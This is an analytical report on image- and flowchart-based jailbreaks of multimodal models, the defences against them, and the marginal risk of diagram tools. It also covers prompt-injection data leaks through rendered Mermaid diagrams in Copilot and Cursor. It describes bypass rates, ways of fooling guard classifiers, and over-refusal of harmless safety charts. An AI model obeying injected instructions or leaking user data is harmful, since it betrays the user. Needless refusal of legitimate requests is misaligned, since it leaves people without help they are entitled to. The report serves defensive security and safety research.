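The second step works because models are better at judging whether their answers are harmful than at writing harmless ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, classified its own answers correctly more than 95% of the time. With ECSO, its share of harmless answers rose by 42.2 points when the harmful words were in the image, and by 37.6 points when a picture had words beneath it. Removing the image helped, as 91.8% of answers on another test were harmless without it, against 85.6% when Gou and colleagues kept it alongside the description.

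On harmless tests, ECSO wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of questions across five models, and MM-Vet scores barely changed because the process ended at step two for most answers. It does take more time, since every question about an image needs at least two calls to the model, and a flagged one needs four.

A flowchart is in some ways ideal for this method, since its labels are already words, but its arrows are harder to describe. If a description of the library chart listed every box but left out which arrow was marked "No", the second answer could send a reader with an expired card straight to the scanner. Gou and colleagues reduce such losses by tailoring the description to the question, but their tests did not include flowcharts. They also acknowledge that ECSO can't make up for weak refusal training on text.

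### Correcting the answer

In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) criticise ECSO for discarding visual detail and AdaShield for covering a narrow range of attacks. Their defence keeps the image throughout. First, a model that matches pictures with captions scores how closely the image resembles a written list of unsafe subjects. A second model scores the finished answer. If both scores indicate danger, the system starts a new answer with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," and generates several versions of each sentence, keeping the safest and most useful. The opening phrase wasn't enough by itself, because models sometimes began with a refusal and then gave harmful content after a word like "However".

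Ding and colleagues report that ETA cut unsafe answers by 87.5% in one group of image-based attacks, and that GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful as the alternatives in 96.6% of comparisons. The image score is likely to be the weak point for diagrams. Ding and colleagues tuned it by comparing harmful images from a safety benchmark with everyday photographs, and a harmful flowchart may look much like any other flowchart.

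Requiring both scores to indicate danger makes this problem worse. Suppose the image check flags 30% of harmful flowcharts, the answer check flags 90% of the resulting answers, and their errors are independent. The system would correct 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, of the harmful answers, compared with 93% if either flag were enough. However, requiring both flags would also disturb fewer harmless requests, 0.1% rather than 6.9% if the checks had false-alarm rates of 5% and 2%. Ding and colleagues chose this condition because it gave the best balance in their tests, but the balance could be different for diagrams.

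### Safety training on images

All these defences compensate for refusal training that did not fully carry over to pictures. A developer can also train the model on harmful pictures. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, added small components to LLaVA-1.5-7B that detect the type and level of risk in an image. They first trained these components with the rest of the model frozen. Then they froze the components and trained the language model to use their signals, mixing in a large amount of harmless material to preserve its other abilities.

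Liu and colleagues report that their training raised the model's average score on a safety benchmark from 6.39 to 8.26, compared with 7.92 for GPT-4V, with little effect on general ability. The training categories included politics, privacy, bullying and illegal activity. These are subjects rather than formats, so the improvement may not extend to a flowchart that is dangerous because of the order of its steps.

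Training adds few or no extra calls once the model is in use. But only someone with access to the model's internals can do it, and collecting good examples is expensive. ECSO can supply some of these examples. When Gou and colleagues trained LLaVA on answers that ECSO had corrected, the model was about as safe as one trained on human-checked answers, or safer.

### A chemistry teacher's flowchart

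Suppose a chemistry teacher uploads a safety flowchart for a school laboratory and asks an assistant to simplify the wording for 14-year-olds. One box reads "Toxic gas possible: do not mix cleaning products". The arrows lead to opening the windows, leaving the room and calling the technician.

A strict input filter can reject a teacher's chart of steps because it contains "toxic gas" and "mix". The filter identifies the topic correctly but misclassifies its purpose, which is to keep children from getting hurt. The teacher may then delete the warning to get the chart accepted, leaving students without the most important box in the chart.

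AdaShield's static instruction could cause the same mistake, because it tells the model to look for text that suggests danger, and every safety chart contains some. The adaptive version would skip the instruction only if the chart didn't resemble the harmful requests in its store, and a chart about chemicals might resemble them. ECSO would probably do better, because the first answer would be a list of sensible precautions, which the model would most likely judge harmless and return. ETA would also leave that answer alone unless both of its checks flagged a problem.

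Some refusals may come from attaching any image, rather than from the chart itself. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching a blank image raised refusals on harmless requests that sounded risky, but made no difference to plainly neutral ones. A question about toxic gas sounds risky, so the teacher might face more refusals just for attaching an image. To find out whether a flowchart causes over-refusal, a tester should therefore compare it with a blank image as well as with typed text.

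Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people. If ten of 10,000 uploaded diagrams would lead to harmful answers, then at the rates Chi and colleagues measured, checking the prompts would flag about six of the harmful cases and 519 harmless ones. Checking the answers would flag about nine harmful cases and 160 harmless ones. Real uploads differ from Meta's test set, and most would probably be easier to classify than the teacher's. Even so, automatic rejection is a poor response when nearly every flagged request is harmless.

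*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a classifier to choose between blocking a request, reframing it with guidance for that kind of risk, and forwarding it unchanged. For the teacher's request, reframing might mean telling the model to keep every warning and add no detail about how the gas forms. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures over-refusal on images, calls the desired result a "safe completion", an answer that helps with the legitimate part of a request without supplying the dangerous part. That seems the right standard for safety charts, because they have to name the hazards they warn about.

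### Whether an output filter makes the input's form irrelevant

An output filter checks the model's answer before it is sent, so in principle it can find harmful instructions whether the request arrived as typed text or as a flowchart. This is a strong argument for checking answers, and the large difference between the two modes of Llama Guard 3 Vision supports it.

The form of the request still affects how many harmful answers reach the filter. If the model produces harmful answers at rate b and the filter misses a share m of them, users receive harmful answers at rate b × m. Suppose b is 20% for typed requests and 60% for flowcharts, and the filter misses 8.4%, the rate implied by Meta's test. The final rates would then be 1.7% and 5.0%. The filter shrinks the gap from 40 percentage points to about 3, but flowcharts remain three times as likely as typed requests to succeed.

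That calculation assumes that the filter works equally well after both kinds of request, which may not be true if it also receives the picture. Chi and colleagues used full knowledge of how their guard worked to make small changes to images that would fool it. The share of harmful prompts it passed as safe rose from 21% to 70%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 6% to 22%. Checking answers was therefore far more robust than checking prompts, though still vulnerable.

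Withholding the picture from the filter would remove this weakness, but the filter could then no longer judge answers that depend on the picture. For example, a user might upload a chart with two branches, ask which is correct, and get the answer "the left one". An operator could run one check with the picture and another on the answer alone, but this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

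The filter must also be able to read the output. Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies written answers, so it could check the labels in diagram code but not a finished picture from an image model. An agent may read a flowchart and then send messages or change files before it writes any final answer, so the filter has to check each action before the agent takes it.

Results also vary by subject. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.995 on answers about weapons of mass destruction and 0.764 on specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance. A company whose users upload treatment flowcharts would learn little from the guard's overall score.

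Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and answers, and for safety-critical uses they suggest limiting image access or adding a text-only check. This is Meta's advice to other developers, and it doesn't establish which filters any company runs in its own assistant. One way to separate a filter's refusals from the model's own, used in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, is to run Google's open model Gemma 3 both without any moderation layer and through Amazon's Bedrock service. Only the provider can make that comparison for a closed model.

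## Whether the tool itself lowers the barrier

A model that answers harmful requests presented as flowcharts has a weakness, but that doesn't mean flowchart software makes harm easier. People can draw boxes and arrows with a pencil, and they may be able to get the same help without a diagram.

What matters is how the software affects the barrier, meaning the skill, time, money and risk of detection that a harmful result costs the person who wants it. Someone with several routes to choose from will normally take the cheapest. If the routes cost c₁, c₂ and so on, the barrier is the smallest of them:

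B = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A new route with difficulty d lowers the barrier only if d is less than B. If the easiest existing route takes ten minutes, a diagram route that takes four saves six minutes, but one that takes 30 doesn't lower the barrier. In practice, the four kinds of difficulty don't convert neatly into minutes, and the easiest route differs from person to person. A programmer may find it easy to run a downloaded model, while someone who has never run one may have only a chat assistant.

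### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines the marginal risk of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk of misuse these models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. For a diagram tool, it is the risk of misuse with the tool available, minus the risk when people have only pencils, older diagram software, search engines and the models they could already use.

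Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the new technology adds risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete.

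They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it to be considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a model adapted for the purpose makes the job much easier for non-experts. So even when an older tool exists, the analyst has to ask whether a lack of skill used to stop people from using it.

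Whether a tool appears to lower the barrier can depend on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that some AI developers compare a new model with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk keeps rising undetected because the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk of the one before, the total reaches 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times the original risk, although no single increase looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns about small marginal risks that accumulate.

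A fixed baseline avoids this problem. The natural way to measure how much effort diagram tools save is to compare them with ordinary diagram software that has no language model. Judging whether diagrams are the easiest route to harmful help requires comparing them with every other route open to the same person today.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that text-to-diagram tools lower the barrier depends on five premises:

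1. Some requests that a model refuses as typed text get through as diagrams.
2. Making a suitable diagram used to be costly.
3. Text-to-diagram tools remove that cost.
4. No other route to the same help is as cheap.
5. What gets through helps someone do harm.

If any of these five premises is false for a given person and model, the tool doesn't lower that person's barrier. The first is true of some models, including the small open ones in the flowchart tests, though recent commercial models showed almost no overall difference between text and images. The other four concern people and their alternatives, which benchmarks of bypass rates don't measure.

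### Drawing was rarely the hard part

*Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* (Zou, Li and Chen, 2024) found that 70 hand-drawn flowcharts got past GPT-4o's safeguards 92.8% of the time, while 520 charts made by a then-current image model did so 19.6% of the time. The paper's first version (Zou and Chen, 2024) concluded that the success of automated attempts depended closely on chart quality. If that is right, the improvement in diagram tools since 2024 has removed an obstacle to such attempts.

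The choice of requests doesn't explain the difference, because the image model's charts did no better on the 70 requests that had hand-drawn versions. But image models of that period were bad at spelling and layout, and nobody had to use one to make a flowchart. Graphviz, PlantUML and Mermaid were free and produced clean boxes with correctly spelled labels from a few typed lines. The low rate for generated charts is evidence that one kind of generator was poor, but we can infer little from it about whether good charts were hard to get.

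The first version also includes a control that the later one lacks. When the 70 requests appeared as plain text in an image, none bypassed the safeguards. This suggests that the flowcharts had an effect beyond that of putting the requests in an image. However, the plain images left out the steps that a flowchart adds, so the control can't separate the effect of the boxes and arrows from that of the extra text.

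The text describing the procedure was the scarce part. In the library example, someone who knows how a library lends books can type the six lines of Mermaid in a few minutes after a glance at the manual, but the renderer gives no help to someone who doesn't know the procedure. With Photoshop, by contrast, the skill lay in using the software. Drawing a flowchart takes so little skill that a tool that does the drawing opens the activity to few new people.

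The new tools may lower the barrier more because language models can also write the labels, but in most cases the larger part of the problem is the failure of the first model's safeguards. If the safeguards work, the model will refuse to write harmful steps in diagram code just as it refuses to write them in a list, or an output filter will catch them. If the safeguards fail, the user has the harmful steps before any picture exists. Turning those steps into a diagram helps the user further only if a second, more capable model then adds detail that the first could not, which could happen.

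### The cost of an attempt and the cost of a success

The bypass rates can be combined with the time each chart takes. Assume that drawing a flowchart by hand takes 30 minutes and generating one takes one minute. These times are illustrative and do not come from Zou and colleagues. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, the average time per success is t / p:

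- by hand, 30 / 0.928, or about 32 minutes
- with the image model, 1 / 0.196, or about 5 minutes

On these assumptions, even the poor generator takes one-sixth of the effort of drawing by hand. Better charts would reduce the effort further, but poor ones would not have protected the model, because someone could keep generating them until one worked.

This reasoning fails if repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. A model that refuses one chart of a request will often refuse the next, because the topic is the same. In the extreme case, the model always answers 19.6% of the requests as generated charts and never answers the other 80.4%. A person with one request then has an 80.4% chance of never getting an answer, however many charts the generator produces.

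A sensible person would try one generated chart and draw by hand if it failed. That takes an average of about 25 minutes per request (1 + 0.804 × 30). If hand-drawn charts work for every request that generated charts do, the overall success rate is still 92.8%, and each success takes about 27 minutes. The generator then saves five minutes, rather than the 27 implied by the simple calculation. Real models probably fall between the two cases, since their answers vary somewhat between attempts.

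The five-minute figure does hold for someone who doesn't care which requests succeed. One attempt at each of 520 different requests would take 520 minutes and, at the reported rate, produce 102 successes. This is one reason to treat automated use at scale separately from use by a person with a single goal.

Time is only one part of the barrier, and the risk of detection is another. If a provider flagged 5% of all attempts, those using generated charts would be flagged about 26 times for every 100 successes, compared with about five times for those using hand-drawn charts. A route that saves time can therefore carry a greater risk of detection if somebody is monitoring the account.

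Comparing today's tools with ordinary diagram software shows more clearly what they add. If typing the labels into such software takes ten minutes, a language model can produce the code in one, and both charts succeed 92.8% of the time, then the time needed per success falls from about 11 minutes to one. An extra ten minutes would stop few people determined to do harm. For a thousand successes, the saving is about 160 hours, which is substantial, but anyone who already had the text could save most of those hours with a short script and no language model.

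### Other routes to the same help

People can often get dual-use information, meaning information with both legitimate and harmful uses, by typing a question to a language model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models, then asked how hard it had been to get such information. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% reported little difficulty. This figure is self-reported, the models date mostly from the first half of 2025, and the participants were working through set research problems rather than asking for a weapon. Still, a flowchart would probably not have helped most of them much.

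An open model is another alternative. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the people who might misuse one into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress how these groups interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. The original developer can't see how they use the model or withdraw it. For requests within such a model's abilities, the risk of detection is much lower than with a hosted assistant, and users don't need a diagram to get past safeguards because these have already been removed.

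Open models have limits as a substitute for closed ones, however. The largest need expensive hardware. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed models. Some developers also filter hazardous material out of the training data, and Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering much better than models corrected after training. Someone who needs knowledge that open models lack may still want a closed one.

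Some closed models are much harder to misuse than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker using its automated toolkit to find a reusable bypass, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a bypass that worked across every domain tested. FAR.AI found no such bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

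A reusable bypass that costs $58 works out to 58 cents per request over 100 requests, and an attacker who has one has little reason to prepare a separate chart for each request. An attacker refused by one company's model can also try another's, so the barrier depends heavily on the weakest model that is capable enough for the task. FAR.AI cautions that its figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with its own tools, and that a skilled attacker could find many more. It also held some attacks back, and it doesn't give separate prices for attacks that use diagrams.

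The comparison could come out differently for tasks that only the best-protected models can do. If every typed bypass for such a model costs thousands of dollars and a flowchart takes a few minutes, a weakness to flowcharts would lower the barrier a great deal. Typed bypasses have been getting harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find bypasses for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a general bypass in every system it tested.

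In the formula, better safeguards for text raise c₁, c₂ and the rest. If a developer doesn't improve its safeguards for images at the same rate, the diagram route stays as easy as it was and eventually becomes the easiest. The marginal risk of diagrams can therefore grow even if the diagram software doesn't change.

For some requests, a person could easily use public information instead of a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that this information is already on the internet. Models are much more useful than search when the person needs scattered facts combined, explained or corrected.

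One objection to all these comparisons is that any company could excuse a weakness by pointing to a weaker rival, and if every company did so, the easiest route would never get harder. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that using competitors' models as a baseline can create a false sense of safety. The objection is a good reason to fix the weakness, but it doesn't show that the diagram tool lowers the barrier for anyone today.

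### From a bypass to real help

The automatic judges that most benchmarks use don't normally check whether harmful instructions would work, or whether the user could carry them out. With flowcharts, it also matters how much the model added. If a chart contains five steps and the answer repeats those steps in full sentences, the user has learned nothing new.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what people could do in a physical laboratory with a model's help. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.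 They had equipment and materials but no instructor.

The companies' safety classifiers were off for the trial, so the group with models had roughly the access someone would have after bypassing those filters. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance.

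Still, the models seem to have helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice would have had trouble noticing.

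The trial could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and more capable models have appeared since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

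Studies of written tasks suggest the opposite. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with the internet but no models had taken four of the tests, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The study was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered many written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds did longer problems, usually one each. The UK AI Security Institute also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the model group.

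These findings are compatible. A model can tell a novice what to do without giving them the manual skill and trained eye that the work requires. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos demonstrate technique. Turning a model's output into a flowchart might make it more dangerous, since putting steps in order and marking decisions could prevent some mistakes. But a flowchart doesn't show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. The trial didn't compare written answers with diagrams, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

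A rough calculation connects a bypass rate with a harmful result. Let b be the bypass rate, u₁ the share of people who complete a task with the model's help, and u₀ the share who complete it without. The overall completion rate is b × u₁ + (1 − b) × u₀. If diagrams raise the bypass rate by Δb, the completion rate rises by:

Δb × (u₁ − u₀)

This example assumes that diagrams raise the bypass rate by 40 percentage points and that the completion rate without model access (u₀) is 6.6%. In a pooled analysis of the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of model access at 1.32 times, which makes the rate with access (u₁) about 8.7%. The overall completion rate then rises by about 0.8 percentage points, or by about 3.6 points at the upper end of their range, 2.35 times. A large change in the bypass rate can therefore have a small effect on what novices achieve, although even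 a fraction of a point could matter if the possible harm is a pandemic.

For other kinds of harm, the model's answer can be used as it is. A scammer needs no laboratory to use a persuasive message, so getting past the safeguards helps immediately. But such text is also especially easy to get in other ways, because a model may write a message that appears harmless but can be used for fraud. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that some existing defences, such as email filters, work on phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

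### Novices, skilled attackers and automated use

The first premise depends mainly on the model. The table gives a judgement on the other four for three kinds of user.

| Premise | Novice | Skilled attacker | Automated use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams used to be costly | No, once the text existed | No | No, since older software could draw them unattended |
| The tools remove that cost | They save minutes | They save minutes | They can save many hours in total |
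| No other route is as cheap | Usually false | Usually false, but possible for the best-protected models | Usually false where an open model is good enough |
| What gets through helps | A little in the laboratory, much more on written tasks | Probably, though direct evidence is thin | Yes, where the text is the finished product |

The argument that text-to-diagram tools lower the barrier for novices fails mainly because a flowchart needs content that novices don't have. If a model will write the harmful steps for them, they have already got past its safeguards in text, and if it won't, the tool has nothing to draw. Many can also get what they want by typing a question or downloading an open model.

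Skilled attackers can write the steps themselves and are better able to use the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong reply and ask a more precise question, which novices often can't. Diagrams might sometimes be a skilled attacker's easiest way into a well-protected model. Even then, the model's weakness with images creates the opportunity, since the attacker could make the chart in minutes with software from the 1990s. Removing text-to-diagram features from assistants would hardly inconvenience them.

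The tool most plausibly lowers the barrier for automated use at scale. Saving a few minutes per chart adds up over thousands of attempts, and someone who needs only some requests to succeed can ignore those that always fail. But high volume also gives a provider more chances to detect the activity, and an operator who wants to avoid detection can run an open model locally. The tool lowers the barrier appreciably only when the task needs a well-protected closed model, that model's safeguards are weaker for diagrams than for text, and its provider fails to notice large numbers of similar uploads. Even then, the tool mostly saves labour, and providers can offset much of that benefit by monitoring uploaded images as closely as typed requests.

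## When the rendered diagram leaks data or runs code

A diagram tool can also harm a user who never asked for anything harmful. If an outsider hides instructions in a document and the user's assistant follows them while drawing a diagram, the diagram can send the user's private data to the outsider.

A rendered diagram can leak data or run code because diagram code can include web links, image addresses, styling rules, and HTML with scripts, depending on the notation and settings. These features do little harm when people draw their own diagrams, but when a language model writes the code, the renderer can't distinguish what the user asked for from what the model picked up in other material it read.

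### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page, and a model obeys them while working for someone else. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models do this because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the document all reach the model as a single sequence of text. The model can't reliably judge each part's authority by its source.

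Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions inside documents, and Willison accepts that this makes the model less likely to follow them. But he doubts that this will always work, because a model doesn't respond the same way every time and an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways.

A model that obeys a hidden instruction doesn't necessarily leak anything. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the three capabilities that together make theft possible:

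- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

If any of the three is missing, a hidden instruction can still spoil a summary, but it can't deliver the user's data to the attacker.

An office assistant usually reads the user's mail, which gives it access to private data and exposes it to text written by strangers. Its maker may believe that it can't send data out if it has no tool for sending messages, but a renderer can provide a way. When a browser opens a link or loads a picture, it sends the web address to the server that hosts the page or picture, and that address can contain text. If an address on a library's website ends in "search=whales", the library's server receives the reader's search term. An address can carry a line from a private email in the same way.

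A link in a diagram sends a request only when the user clicks it, but an image usually loads as soon as the diagram appears, and styling rules can make the browser request files automatically. A script may also be able to read the rest of the page and act with the signed-in user's permissions.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a user's mail and files and could draw clickable Mermaid diagrams. In October 2025, the security researcher Adam Logue disclosed a flaw in how these features worked together. According to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025), instructions hidden in a spreadsheet could lead Copilot to put private data, such as recent emails, behind a link in a diagram. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server.

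The spreadsheet was the untrusted content, the mail search provided the private data, and the link was a way to send that data out. All three were ordinary features, and Mermaid worked as designed, since it supports clickable boxes. The mistake was to let a model that had read a stranger's document write working links into its answer. Users were also more likely to trust the link because it appeared inside Microsoft's own product.

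Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, then confirmed it and fixed it by September, before Logue disclosed it publicly. The fix removed interactive links from the diagrams that Copilot renders. daily.dev, a site that summarises posts for programmers, gives the same account of the fix and adds that Logue received no bounty because Copilot was outside the scope of Microsoft's bug bounty programme at the time.

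This repair doesn't stop Copilot from following hidden instructions, but it was still a good choice. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a summary of a malicious document, the model follows the hidden instructions 10% of the time, and 20% of the people who then see the link click it. The expected number of leaks is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 20. Training the model to follow the instructions half as often would leave 10 leaks. Removing the link prevents all leaks by that route, however often the model follows the instructions, and users lose only a feature that most diagrams don't need.

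### Leaks that need no click

If the diagram loads a picture automatically, the 20% drops out of the calculation and the expected number of leaks rises to 100. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. Mermaid diagrams in Cursor's chat could contain images from outside servers, so after a successful prompt injection an attacker could use the request for an image to send out sensitive information.

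The hidden instructions could come from a web page, an uploaded image or source code. Source code is a serious risk for programmers, because they routinely open projects that strangers wrote. According to the entry, a malicious model could also trigger the leak at will, and a backdoor or a hallucination could trigger it too. A renderer therefore has to treat the model's output as untrusted even if nothing the model has read contains hidden instructions.

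Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), an entry from about two months after the first, records further ways around the fix. Cursor closed these in version 1.7.

The table compares these cases with EchoLeak and SearchLeak, two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that didn't depend on diagrams.

| Product and flaw | Made public | Severity | Click needed? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
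| Copilot, EchoLeak | June 2025 | Critical | No | Microsoft updated the service |
| Cursor, images in Mermaid diagrams | August 2025 | 4.4 (medium) | No | Version 1.3, later found incomplete |
| Cursor, the same route again | October 2025 | 5.9 (medium) | No | Version 1.7 |
| Copilot, links in Mermaid diagrams | October 2025 | "Serious" in Red Hot Cyber's report | Yes | Microsoft removed the interactive links |
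| Copilot Enterprise, SearchLeak | June 2026 | Critical | Yes | Microsoft updated the service |

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. For flaws like Cursor's, the base score is an impact score plus an exploitability score, rounded up to one decimal place. Both Cursor entries imply an impact score of 3.6, for a high loss of confidentiality and no damage to files or service. The August entry has a lower exploitability score, about 0.7 compared with 2.2 in the October entry, because its rating is based on an attacker who already has high privileges.

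Intruder, a security company that tracks such flaws, lists a second score of 7.5, or "high", for the August flaw. This score is based on the assumptions that the attacker needs no privileges and that the attack is easy. Someone who plants text on a public web page doesn't need an account with Cursor, so the August entry seems to overstate the privileges an attacker needs. It is harder to say whether the attack is easy, because that depends on how often the planted text works on the model. The same leak can be rated "medium" or "high" depending on such assumptions, which matters to buyers who compare products by these scores.

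### How new exits appear after old ones close

EchoLeak was the best-known leak of this kind before the diagram cases. A single email could make Copilot leak data it had retrieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Aim Labs, which found the flaw, called it the first zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim didn't have to click anything. Willison (2025) described it as another case of the lethal trifecta and an extended form of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

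Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out the fix by 11 June. Logue reported the diagram flaw about two months later, so the EchoLeak fix evidently didn't block leaks through diagrams. A diagram renderer adds little risk to a product that already leaks data through ordinary links and pictures. But once the maker has blocked those routes, a renderer with its own links and images may be the easiest remaining way for data to leak.

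SearchLeak shows that a block on outside requests can fail too. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw found by the security company Varonis that put emails and authentication codes at risk. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack began when a user clicked a malicious link, and it got around the block through Bing, Microsoft's search service, which Copilot trusted.

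In December 2026, Simonovich announced three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) summarises them. The user didn't need to open the malicious email. Once Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request, data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and gains from publicity about them, but the flaws were evidently real, since Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November.

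The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML pages. The flaw, since patched, could leak chats even with the stricter Lockdown Mode switched on. Like a diagram renderer, an HTML preview displays content that a model may have written under an outsider's influence.

### Demonstrated flaws and known attacks

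Researchers demonstrated these leaks and reported them to the companies, but that doesn't mean criminals have used them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked exploitation as "none" for both Cursor flaws when it assessed them in August and October 2025, and judged that attackers could not readily automate either one. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Cato knew of no real attacks that used ReLeak.

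A later estimate for the second Cursor flaw is also low. In October 2026, GCVE's entry listed a predicted 0.29% chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. About four in five flaws rated by the same prediction system scored higher. The fix was a year old by then, so the score is weak evidence of the risk when most users were still exposed.

Summaries of these cases sometimes blur the distinction between an attack that could steal data and one that did. The OECD's partly AI-generated entry on SearchLeak describes the flaw as "directly causing harm" through the theft of data, while SC Media describes an attack developed by Varonis researchers that could let someone steal data.

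The lack of known attacks is only modest evidence that none took place. The victim of an automatic leak sees a diagram and perhaps a missing picture, and the request for that picture resembles ordinary web traffic. The best evidence is probably in the provider's logs, if the provider keeps them long enough and knows what to look for. It is fair to conclude that these leaks were practical, but nobody has publicly tied a theft to one of the diagram flaws.

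### Flaws in the renderer itself

In the Copilot and Cursor cases, the product allowed features that were too dangerous for model-written diagrams. A renderer can also fail to enforce its own limits. *CVE-2026-41148*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, records that Mermaid didn't properly clean the styling text in some diagrams, so a diagram could add styling rules to the web page around it. An attacker could use this to deface the page, track its visitors or leak certain hidden details of its contents.

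OSV's *GHSA-87f9-hvmw-gh4p* describes a related flaw involving the fonts and themes that a diagram can set. Mermaid's maintainers fixed both flaws in versions 10.9.6 and 11.15.0. But many products include their own copy of Mermaid, and their users remain exposed until the product's maker updates it.

Exploiting either flaw doesn't require a language model. On a shared website, any member who can post a diagram could do it. When a member uses an assistant, an outsider without an account could do it too, by sending that member a document from which the assistant then writes the diagram.

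Mermaid's documentation makes site owners responsible for distinguishing trustworthy users from untrustworthy ones. An owner may reasonably trust every employee, but an employee's assistant may have just read a stranger's email. The owner therefore needs to consider both who requested the diagram and what the model has read.

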